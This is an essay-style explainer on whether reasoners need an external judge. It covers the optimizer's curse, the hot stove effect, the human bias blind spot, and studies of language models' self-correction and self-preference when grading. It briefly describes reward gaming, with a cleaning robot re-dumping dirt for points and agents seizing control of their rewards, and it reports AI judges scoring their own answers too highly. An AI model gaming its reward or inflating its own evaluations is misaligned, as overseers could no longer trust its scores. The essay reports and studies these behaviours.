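# Does intelligence need an external judge? Self-evaluation, independent checking and the regress of checkers

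## What does it mean to say that intelligence needs an external judge?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among options to reach a goal, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Many agents can also look back at a choice and judge whether it was good. This self-evaluation can fail because an agent that reasoned badly when it chose may reason badly in the same way when it checks, and so approve its own mistake. Philosophers have long asked whether anyone can escape this problem without outside help, and logicians, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on their own versions of the question. It also matters in practice, because people who build AI systems need to know when to trust a system's confidence in its own answer.

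### A planner and three projects

Suppose a town planner has money for one project a year, and the options are a bridge, a clinic and a reservoir. The objective, which the planner wants to maximize, is the benefit to the town in millions of dollars after costs. Nobody knows in advance how a project will turn out, so the planner uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's worth times its probability. The planner gives the bridge a 60 percent chance of going well, which would be worth $20 million, and a 40 percent chance of going badly, which would be worth $5 million. Its expected value, in millions of dollars, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14.

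| Project | Worth if it goes well | Worth if it goes badly | Planner's chance of going well | Planner's expected value | Chance according to records | Expected value from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 20 | 5 | 60% | 14 | 40% | 11 |
| Clinic | 13 | 11 | 50% | 12 | 50% | 12 |
| Reservoir | 18 | 2 | 50% | 10 | 75% | 14 |

The planner, who has always liked bridges and distrusted dams, picks the bridge without looking at the public building records of neighboring towns. The reservoir ranks first when the options are judged by those records. An optimal choice is the option that scores highest on a stated objective, given what the agent could know and do. The planner could have read the records, so the optimal choice was the reservoir.

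Before signing, the planner rechecks the decision. The arithmetic and the objective are both right. The bridge still comes out as the best option, because the check uses the same 60 percent figure as the original choice.

### The argument in premises

The case for an external judge generalizes from the planner.

1. An agent ranks its options by its own estimates of their value.
2. Faults in those estimates also affect the agent's check of its choice, because the check draws on the same estimates.
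3. So the agent's approval of its choice does not reveal the faults.
4. Faults that nobody detects persist, and they bias later choices.
5. So the agent needs an independent check.

Premise 2 is the easiest to attack, because a second look does catch some errors. If the planner had added up the bridge's value as 19, redoing the sum would probably have exposed the mistake, since people rarely make the same slip twice in the same place. The premise holds only for faults that affect both choosing and checking, such as a bias toward bridges.

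Even those may be open to correction from the inside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues in *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* that the human brain is a flawed lens that can understand its own flaws and correct for them. He once asked people in an online chatroom whether they expected a nuclear war within twenty years. One man expected none for a hundred years and, when pressed, gave his reason as "pure hope". Anyone who notices this can also see that the hope would be just as strong if war were coming, and can discount the belief. The planner could likewise lower the estimate for the bridge. But knowing about a bias gives only the direction of the correction. Its size, here the gap between 60 percent and 40, has to come from somewhere else, because the planner's feel for bridges is what is in doubt.

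Premise 3 has some support from language models. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave two families of leading models 86 problems from a mathematics competition, all with whole-number answers that can be graded without dispute. The models produced a correct answer within eight attempts at a problem far more often than they could pick it out by their own judgment.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on what happens after the choice. Suppose the planner builds several bridges, sees only two in five go well, and lowers the bridge's estimate to 11. (The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be an overestimate, so the results are usually disappointing.) The clinic now ranks first at 12, and clinics turn out as expected. From then on the planner learns nothing about the reservoir, so its estimate stays at 10. An agent tends to discover an overestimate by acting on it, but an underestimate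 keeps the agent away from the experience that would correct it.

A forum user makes a related complaint about revision in *The Illusion of Iterative Improvement*. The user had ChatGPT rewrite a document several times, with a better prompt each time, and the last version was not the best. This is a single anecdote, and ChatGPT itself compared the versions, so it is poor evidence that a model cannot tell when it has stopped improving. A commenter replies, more usefully, that a system can make its output more coherent without a signal of what is correct, but that large gains in reasoning need such a signal, which programming supplies more readily than prose does.

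Suppose the town accepts the argument and hires an auditor. Premises 1 to 4 are about reasoners in general, so they also apply to the auditor, who ranks possible verdicts by her own estimates and reviews them with the same faculties. Either she needs an auditor, who needs another, and so on with no obvious end, or some reasoner may go unchecked. If some reasoner may go unchecked, it is unclear why the planner could not have been that reasoner.

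### Standards, evidence and checkers

Part of the trouble lies in the phrase "external judge", which can mean an external standard, external evidence or an external checker.

An external standard is a measure of success that the agent does not set for itself. For the planner, it is the benefit to the town, not the planner's satisfaction with the bridge. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a widely used textbook, considered asking agents to rate themselves and saw that some could not answer and "others would delude themselves". In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* from a later edition, they add that if an agent's opinion of itself defined success, the agent could become perfectly rational just by believing that it was. They advise designers to score the state of the world instead. An external measure can still be a bad one. A cleaning robot that earns points for the amount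 of dirt it sucks up does best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. If it earns points for a clean floor, it has no reason to do this.

"External" here means outside the agent's control, not necessarily outside its body. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards), counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as outside it. A robot may compute its reward in its own circuits and know exactly how the computation works, but the reward is still external because it defines the task and the robot cannot change it.

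External evidence is information about how a choice turned out that does not come from the agent's own account. Traffic counts on the finished bridge and the neighboring towns' records are both external evidence. The agent must also be able to use this evidence. Russell and Norvig's example of an agent that fails to do so is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and continues with the same plan, even after dozens of interruptions.

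An external checker is another reasoner or procedure that examines the choice, such as an auditor, a referee or a program that checks a proof line by line. A checker does not necessarily bring any evidence. For example, an auditor who shares the planner's preference for bridges and has not read the records either will approve the bridge.

Keeping these apart helps explain a view that seems to contradict the argument. Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, held that an AI system can gain and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. If people have to find the errors, he argued, the system can never grow beyond what people can monitor and understand. The judge therefore has to be internal, but his examples still allow for external evidence. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, verified each move by searching through the positions it could lead to,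 but it scored those positions with a formula that people had tuned and that it never assessed. The planner's second look is similar, because it is careful work based on numbers that nobody tests. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, also had no outside reasoner to consult, but it assessed and improved its scoring formula by learning from wins and losses.

Sutton has since extended the idea to discovery. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he holds that a system that generates new ideas without evaluating them discovers nothing, because it has no way to choose which ones to keep. The evaluation can come from people choosing among outputs, or from rules that determine whether a position is checkmate, a proof is formally valid or a program runs.

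### Choosing well and knowing it

Suppose the planner had chosen the reservoir by drawing lots. The choice would have been optimal without the planner knowing it. An auditor who then went through the records would change nothing about the choice, but she would give the planner a reason to believe it was optimal.

Good choices can also end badly. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks for a yes or a no. A player who says yes gets the note. After a few rounds any sensible player says yes every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. Yes was still the most intelligent answer, given what the player knew, and a less intelligent player who had missed the pattern and said no would have survived by luck. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence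 about the quality of a choice, and an agent that judged itself by single outcomes would sometimes learn the wrong lesson.

The computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan draw a similar distinction between accuracy and trust in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. An AI system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. Trust is the assumption that the system is accurate. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, in their strict senses of those terms.

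### Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence

Whether intelligence needs a judge also depends on what intelligence is, and Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, still finds no consensus among researchers. Legg and Hutter's definition has the merit of being exact. They distill a range of expert opinion into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn the phrase into a formula:

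Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent: a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability to each possible next action.
- μ is an environment: a rule that takes the history and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next and for its next reward, a number that indicates how good its situation is.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
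- V(π, μ) is an expected value, as in the planner's table: the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe weighs 1/1,024 and one that takes 11 bits weighs 1/2,048.
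- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's intelligence.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They also favor agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue does superbly at chess but can do almost nothing else, so it scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in general, and Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition rather than a test.

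The standard in this framework is external by definition, since the reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter considered the objection that people's rewards seem to be internal, like the pain of touching something hot. They replied that the framework would be meaningless if an agent had complete control over its rewards, because the agent could give itself the maximum reward forever. They thought that, strictly, a separate goal system should interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly, but they treated this system as part of the environment for convenience.

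The formula doesn't include a checker, though. An agent's score depends on how well it acts, and nobody, including the agent, needs to verify any single choice. Legg and Hutter accept that even a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers, which never reviews anything, would count as highly intelligent if it did well across enough environments.

Someone still has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference computer could change how agents compare, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple computers. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect can be large. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, achieves the highest possible Υ on its own reference computer, but can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. On some reference computers,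 an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". They grant that the computers in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which ones are natural.

Their work also bears on premise 4. AIXI starts from a prior, an initial set of probabilities for the environments it might be in, and updates it on what it observes. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one particular policy, but never gives any reward after the agent first departs from it. In a version with a threshold of 0.1, the agent gives this environment a probability of about 91 percent. Departing from the policy can then be worth at most about 0.09, so the agent stays as long as it expects more than 0.1 from the policy. While it stays,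 this environment and the ordinary one produce the same observations, so the 91 percent never changes. AIXI gets stuck this way without making any calculation errors, and the planner's mistake about the reservoir has the same structure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to converge on optimal action.

An agent with a bad prior can sometimes recover without a second reasoner. In some environments where no mistake is permanent, it comes to act optimally if it looks far enough ahead. In other environments, exploration can help. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent, BayesExp, whose performance approaches the optimum on average over time, whatever the reference computer. It does this by trying actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. Leike and Hutter doubt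 that approaching the optimum in this sense is a good criterion, because the agent can also meet it by falling into a trap and then behaving optimally inside the trap.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

"Intelligence needs an external judge" can now mean either of two things.

The strong claim is that an agent is not intelligent unless something outside it judges it, however well it chooses. If the judge is a standard, Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence comes close to making this true by definition. If the judge is a checker, a defender of the strong claim has to explain why an agent that does well across a vast range of environments, with nobody checking its choices, is not intelligent.

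The weak claim is that an agent may choose optimally on its own but can't be justifiably confident that it has done so until something outside it has tested the choice. The planner who drew lots and got the reservoir lacked this justification. An opponent would have to show that an agent can justify its confidence without outside help, perhaps in the way Yudkowsky's lens corrects for its flaws. A defender would have to explain what justifies the judge's own confidence.

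## Why is the chosen option usually worse than the chooser expected?

Even a planner that didn't favor bridges should expect its chosen option to disappoint. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This holds even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any one option average out to zero.

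### The optimizer's curse

Suppose two projects are each worth exactly $10 million, and the planner's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be $9 million or $11 million. Each estimate is right on average. But the planner picks the project with the higher estimate, which is $11 million unless both estimates are $9 million, and that happens a quarter of the time. The winning estimate therefore averages 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 9 = $10.5 million, and the planner should expect the chosen project to fall short of its estimate by half a million dollars.

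Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any number of options, which compares the option the agent picks with the one that is truly best. The picked option's estimate is at least as high, because the agent picked it, and its true value is no higher, because the other option is the best. So the picked option's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does. For the best option, this excess averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and the errors don't affect which option is best, so for the picked option it must average zero or more.

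Smith and Winkler's main example has three options that are all worth zero. The estimates follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centered on zero, with a standard deviation, or typical error, of one. The highest estimate is too low only if all three are too low, which has a probability of one in eight. Calculating the average of the highest estimate requires some calculus, in which φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a single estimate falls below x.

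- All three estimates fall below x with probability Φ(x)³, so the highest one has the density 3Φ(x)²φ(x).
- Its average is the integral of x × 3Φ(x)²φ(x), which integration by parts turns into the integral of 6Φ(x)φ(x)².
- Since φ(x)² is the same at x and −x, and Φ(x) and Φ(−x) average one half, this equals the integral of 3φ(x)², which is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85.

The options are worth nothing, so the expected disappointment is the full 0.85. If the planner's estimates had a standard deviation of $4 million, the expected disappointment would be $3.4 million.

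The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, because a longer list is more likely to contain an estimate that is much too high by chance. Smith and Winkler put it at 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The winners may have overpaid, or the losers may have bid too little. Classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 are better evidence of overpayment because the value is known, and the winning bid averaged $10.01.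 Group size also mattered, with groups of six or seven bidders losing money and groups of three or four making some.

Options that truly differ in value reduce the disappointment, because luck is then less likely to decide which one comes first. Smith and Winkler spaced the three true values evenly and varied the distance between neighbors. Their original figures were wrong because of an error in their simulation, which a consultant, Tim Nieman, brought to their attention. Smith and Winkler (2007) then published a correction:

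| Distance between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a distance of 1, the original paper gave 0.22, which is less than half the correct figure. The old numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

Errors that all the options share do less harm. If the planner overestimates how fast the town will grow, every project may look better by about the same amount, and the ranking stays right. In the example with two projects, suppose the estimates are always both too high or both too low. The winning estimate then averages 10 and the curse disappears, although each estimate is still off by a million dollars.

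### When the curse changes the choice

If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the curse usually doesn't make the choice worse. The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the agent expects too much of it. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* stresses this point. When some estimates are noisier than others, the curse can also lead the agent to choose a worse option.

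A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine can be off by almost 20 in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine of those boxes contain 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

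In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated the same problem for a charity evaluator comparing 30 programs. The programs' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half the programs had good evidence, with errors of 50 lives, and half were speculative, with errors of 200. The speculative programs were no better on average, yet one of them ranked first 93 percent of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Ignoring the speculative programs would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

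### Correcting the estimates without a judge

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, using Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The agent needs three numbers: the average true value of options of this kind, m; the standard deviation of those true values, τ; and the standard deviation of its own errors, σ. If both the values and the errors follow bell curves, then once the agent has an estimate V, the probability density of a true value μ is proportional to

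exp(−(μ − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2σ²)

The first factor falls as μ moves away from the prior average, and the second falls as μ moves away from the estimate. Their product is another bell curve, which peaks where (V − μ)/σ² = (μ − m)/τ². Solving for μ gives

corrected estimate = αV + (1 − α)m, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ/τ)²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate toward the prior average. In titotal's simulation, m is 0 and τ is 100. For a program with good evidence, α is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For a speculative program, α is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the same estimate shrinks to 50. A speculative program therefore needs an estimate four times as high as that of a program with good evidence to rank equally with it. With this correction, the evaluator chose a program with good evidence 90 percent of the time, and it chose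 the right kind of program about three quarters of the time.

One round of adjustment is enough if m, τ and σ are right. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates, so the agent may face the same problem again, in a regress of corrections much like the regress of checkers. But with the right values, each corrected estimate is the average true value of options with that estimate. Since the agent selects using only the estimates, ranking first gives no further reason to lower an option's estimate.

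This weakens premise 3 of the argument, that an agent's approval of its own choice does not reveal its faults. Before it builds anything, an agent can work out without a judge that its highest estimate is probably too high and by how much, but only if it has the right three numbers.

The estimates alone don't provide all the values this correction needs. In titotal's simulation, the true effects of the well-supported options have a standard deviation of 100 lives and the errors have one of 50, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112. Swapping the 100 and the 50 would give the same spread, but α would then be 0.2, and an estimate of 250 should shrink to 50 instead of 200. Estimating the same option several times would help to distinguish the two cases, because random errors vary between attempts. It wouldn't expose an error that recurs every time, such as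 the planner's bias toward bridges. If the same feeling produces both the planner's estimate of 14 and a prior average of 14 for bridges, the corrected estimate is 14 whatever α is.

The best source for these numbers is a record of past predictions and how they turned out. This is external evidence that an agent can use without asking another reasoner to check its work. But titotal points out that such records are hardest to get where the uncertainty is greatest. Partly for this reason, GiveWell, which evaluates charities, does not explicitly correct for the curse, and it believes that its close scrutiny of programs already reduces the problem. (It does multiply the measured benefit of deworming programs by 0.13, because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment.) titotal is not entirely convinced, because GiveWell seems to examine each program separately and leave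 out the effect of choosing among them.

An agent also has to know its objective to choose the right correction. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best way to correct the results of randomized experiments depends on what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

### Checking a choice with the model that made it

Many people test a choice against the same model that produced it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*. Each paper built a model from data, used it to find a better policy, for example for pricing or health care, and reported how much the policy would gain. In 53 of the papers the reported gain was a model's prediction, and in 35 it came from the same model that had selected the policy. Premise 2 applies here, since any error that made a policy look good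 to the optimizer makes it look just as good in the evaluation.

Bastani and colleagues tested how much this can matter by simulating a program that assigns refugees to cities. They designed the simulation so that no policy could do better than random assignment at getting refugees into jobs. The usual method still produced estimated gains of around 60 percent. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent.

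Evaluating the first model's choice with a second model trained on fresh data removes errors due to chance, but not errors that both models make because of how they work. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example. To put numbers on it, suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits the data well, with a typical error of about 6. But the line keeps rising, so its highest prediction is a benefit of 99.5 at a dose of 1, where the real benefit is zero. With enough data, a second straight line would be practically identical to the first, so it would also predict the greatest benefit at that dose.

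Bastani and colleagues prefer to evaluate policies by actual outcomes. If a program has assigned refugees at random, an evaluator can look at those who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them and count how many found work, weighting each person to allow for how likely that assignment was. The result is imprecise if few people match. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the teams behind the refugee studies produced estimates that did not rely on a model in this way. These established that the team's policy brought gains, although the original evaluation could not have justified confidence in the policy.

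### Options that never get a second chance

An agent can learn from a disappointing choice, but it gets no such signal when it wrongly rejects an option, as with the planner's reservoir. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. The planner distrusted dams from the start, but one unlucky result can produce the same effect in an agent with no prior prejudice.

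Suppose the planner hires one of two contractors each year, trying each once and then always hiring the one with the better average so far. Contractor A's jobs are worth $10 million on average and contractor B's $12 million, but B's first job goes badly.

| Year | Contractor hired | Result | Planner's estimate of A | Planner's estimate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 14 | 14 | none yet |
| 2 | B | 6 | 14 | 6 |
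| 3 | A | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | A | 10 | 10.7 | 6 |
| 5 | A | 8 | 10 | 6 |

By year 5 the planner has corrected the overestimate of A but still underestimates B by as much as before, which costs the town an average of $2 million a year. The planner has no reason to suspect this, because A now performs as expected.

This can happen even if an agent only tries an option less often, rather than avoiding it entirely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose results average zero, with a standard deviation of one. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The first two results make up a sixth of the final average after a good start but two thirds after a bad one, so later results dilute early good luck more than early bad luck. Across learners, the final averages have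 a mean of −0.141, and about 59 percent of them are below zero.

Bayes' rule is only a partial remedy. It corrects for the optimizer's curse by shrinking estimates toward the prior average, but it can't provide the results of trials that never took place. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners with the right prior are not biased as a group. Yet when results are noisy, about 58 percent of them still end up believing that the option is worse than the prior average. The others balance this out with favorable beliefs that are more extreme and based on more trials.

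To get those results, the agent has to keep trying options that look bad, and some of them will be bad. Denrell and March found that agents that learn more slowly or less precisely are more willing to try risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with poor ones. It often makes sense to abandon an option after a few bad results, even though the agent will sometimes be wrong about it. An agent can therefore act sensibly and still hold a false belief that nothing will correct. This counts against using premise 4 to show that every such belief needs a checker.

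Sometimes the agent can learn about rejected options without trying them. In an experiment by Fetchenhauer and Dunning (*Psychological Science*, 2010), people watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game with money. On the whole they underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when they were paid to be accurate. Participants who learned only about the strangers they had trusted remained more cynical than those who learned about everyone. Information about the rejected strangers was enough to make participants less cynical, without anyone examining their reasoning.

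It is less clear how much the hot stove effect explains outside such settings. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* notes that the effect was important in some experiments and weak in others. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people made repeated choices while the value of an option changed. When they saw only the results of their own choices, they picked the better option 44 percent of the time if the change was an improvement and 67 percent if it was a decline. When they saw the results of both options, the gap narrowed but remained, at 52 and 64 percent, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The research summary *Hot Stove Effect* cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that executives took on less debt and invested less if they had previously worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial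 shocks. This fits the theory, but these executives may simply have learned that debt is dangerous.

### Disappointment without wishful thinking

The optimizer's curse and the hot stove effect both affect even agents that want only to be right. Motivated bias, in which an agent's wishes influence its beliefs, is a separate problem, though it can add to the curse. When several people supply estimates and some are more optimistic than others, the highest estimate also tends to come from an optimist. *Decision System Engineering* gives the example of corporate takeovers, where the winning bidder may overpay out of hubris.

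An auditor who sees that the town's projects regularly fall short of their forecasts therefore can't conclude that the planner is biased. If an honest planner chooses among three equally good projects, the chosen one will fall short by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and the same would happen to any equally skilled replacement. An honest planner could correct this by shrinking the estimates toward the town's past results, but shrinking them toward a personal hunch about bridges wouldn't fix it.

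## How well do people and AI models judge their own reasoning?

An honest planner can correct for the optimizer's curse with arithmetic and a good record of past projects, but a planner biased toward bridges has to notice the bias first. Psychologists have found that people notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves. Language models have related problems, but the size and even the direction of these problems depend on the model and how researchers measure them.

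### The bias blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave Stanford students short descriptions of common biases, such as the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on circumstances. The students rated how strongly each bias affected them and the average American, and on the whole they rated themselves as less biased. They may have been right, but students who compared themselves with their classmates gave similar answers. Those answers can't be right on the whole, because the members of a class can't on average be less biased than the average member.

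In a second experiment, most students rated themselves as better than their peers on various personal qualities. After reading a description of this tendency, most of them still insisted that their ratings were accurate. In a third experiment, participants thought a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result was biased but considered their own similar one fair.

Pronin and Kugler (2007) argued in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* that people think they are less biased than others because they judge others by their actions but look for their own biases by introspection. A bias usually leaves no trace in conscious thought, so they don't find one. A planner who has chosen five bridges in a row remembers weighing the options carefully and doesn't remember favoring bridges, while a stranger who sees the five choices may well suspect a bias. In one of the paper's experiments, participants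 who had first read about the limits of introspection no longer claimed to be less biased than others.

This changed what people said about themselves, but it may not have improved their reasoning. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, studied classic errors of judgment such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Students with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as those of other students, though an able student might have good grounds for claiming to be less biased than most. They also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. Someone can admit to being biased in general and still not find the bias in a particular judgment.

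### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people judge their own reasoning without knowing it was theirs. One problem described a shop that sells apples, among other products, and said that none of the apples are organic. Participants had to choose what follows about the fruit in the shop. The right answer is that some of the fruit is not organic. It doesn't follow that none of the fruit is organic, because the shop may also sell organic pears.

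Participants solved several such problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own argument as another person's and attributed a different answer to the participant. Many participants noticed the swap. Among those who didn't, 56 percent in the first experiment and 58 percent in the second rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when their original answer was wrong than when it was right, so they were not just finding fault with everything.

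The result has two weaknesses. It leaves out the people who noticed the swap, who may have thought harder about their answers in the first place. And some participants may have been defending whichever answer they believed was theirs. But such loyalty doesn't explain why they were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones. They used the same faculties both times, but apparently more carefully when they thought they were checking a stranger's argument. This is some evidence against premise 2 of the argument for an external judge, that faults in an agent's estimates also affect its check.

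Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* that the difference arises because reasoning evolved to persuade other people and to evaluate their arguments. A speaker can start with a weak argument and improve it if the listener objects, so the speaker gains little from criticizing it beforehand. The listener has more to lose from accepting a bad argument and should be more demanding.

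The theory predicts that people will often do better by arguing with each other than by thinking alone. Moshman and Geil (1998) compared individuals with groups on a well-known puzzle. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose which cards must be turned over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The answer is the vowel and the odd number, since only these can break the rule. Nine percent of individuals got it right, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six.

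Jonathan Evans (2011) replied in *Reasoning Is for Thinking, Not Just for Arguing* that the theory fits the evidence that people rationalize but neglects the evidence that they also reason alone to solve new problems and to imagine the consequences of a decision. The town planner is an example, since a badly chosen bridge costs the town money whether or not anyone objects. Evans's reply concerns the purpose of reasoning and doesn't affect Trouche and colleagues' finding, but the dispute matters for how much an agent can do alone. An outside critic may be hard to replace if people leave criticism to others because reasoning evolved that way, but if they do so mostly out of habit, they may be able to learn to read their own arguments as a stranger would.

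### Language models that correct others but not themselves

Early attempts to have language models correct themselves went badly. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and revise their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers, a form of external evidence, to decide when the model should stop revising.

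Those models are long out of date, and the experiments left it unclear whether the models couldn't recognize their mistakes or just didn't look for them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. In one condition the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own unfinished answer. Everything else was identical. Tsui then measured how often the model still arrived at the right answer, and defined the blind spot as

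1 − (accuracy after the error in its own answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80 percent of the user's errors but only 20 percent of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models. The errors ranged from mistakes in long mathematical solutions to the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, which a model could correct in a user's message but leave uncorrected in its own answer.

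These models had the knowledge to correct their own errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. Qwen3-14B can run with its reasoning mode on or off. It recovered from errors in its own answer 12 percent of the time with the mode off, 84 percent with it on, and 87 percent with it off but "Wait" added.

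Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Developers usually fine-tune ordinary chat models on polished answers, and the median answer in several popular datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Fine-tuning a small model on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76 percent.

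Planted errors are a special case, however, because the model might never have made them. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. They could have caught that share in their own work but didn't. They may have been able to catch some of the others too, but many were probably too hard for them to catch, whoever seemed to have written them. So premise 2 looks weak for planted errors and much stronger for the errors that models actually make.

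### Do models favor their own answers?

Developers and researchers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and sometimes a model has to grade its own. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output higher than it deserves. It is difficult to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. Two studies from 2026 handled this problem differently and reached different conclusions.

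Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared how different models ranked the same answer. If the other seven models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +1. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

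This method accounts for a model's strength by comparing how it ranks its own answers with how the other judges rank them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of the competing answers, but the panel also ranked it first by a wide margin, so its bias was 0.97 places, which is below average. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answers in only 18.8 percent of comparisons, yet it still placed them a little higher than the other judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so favoring their own names doesn't explain it.

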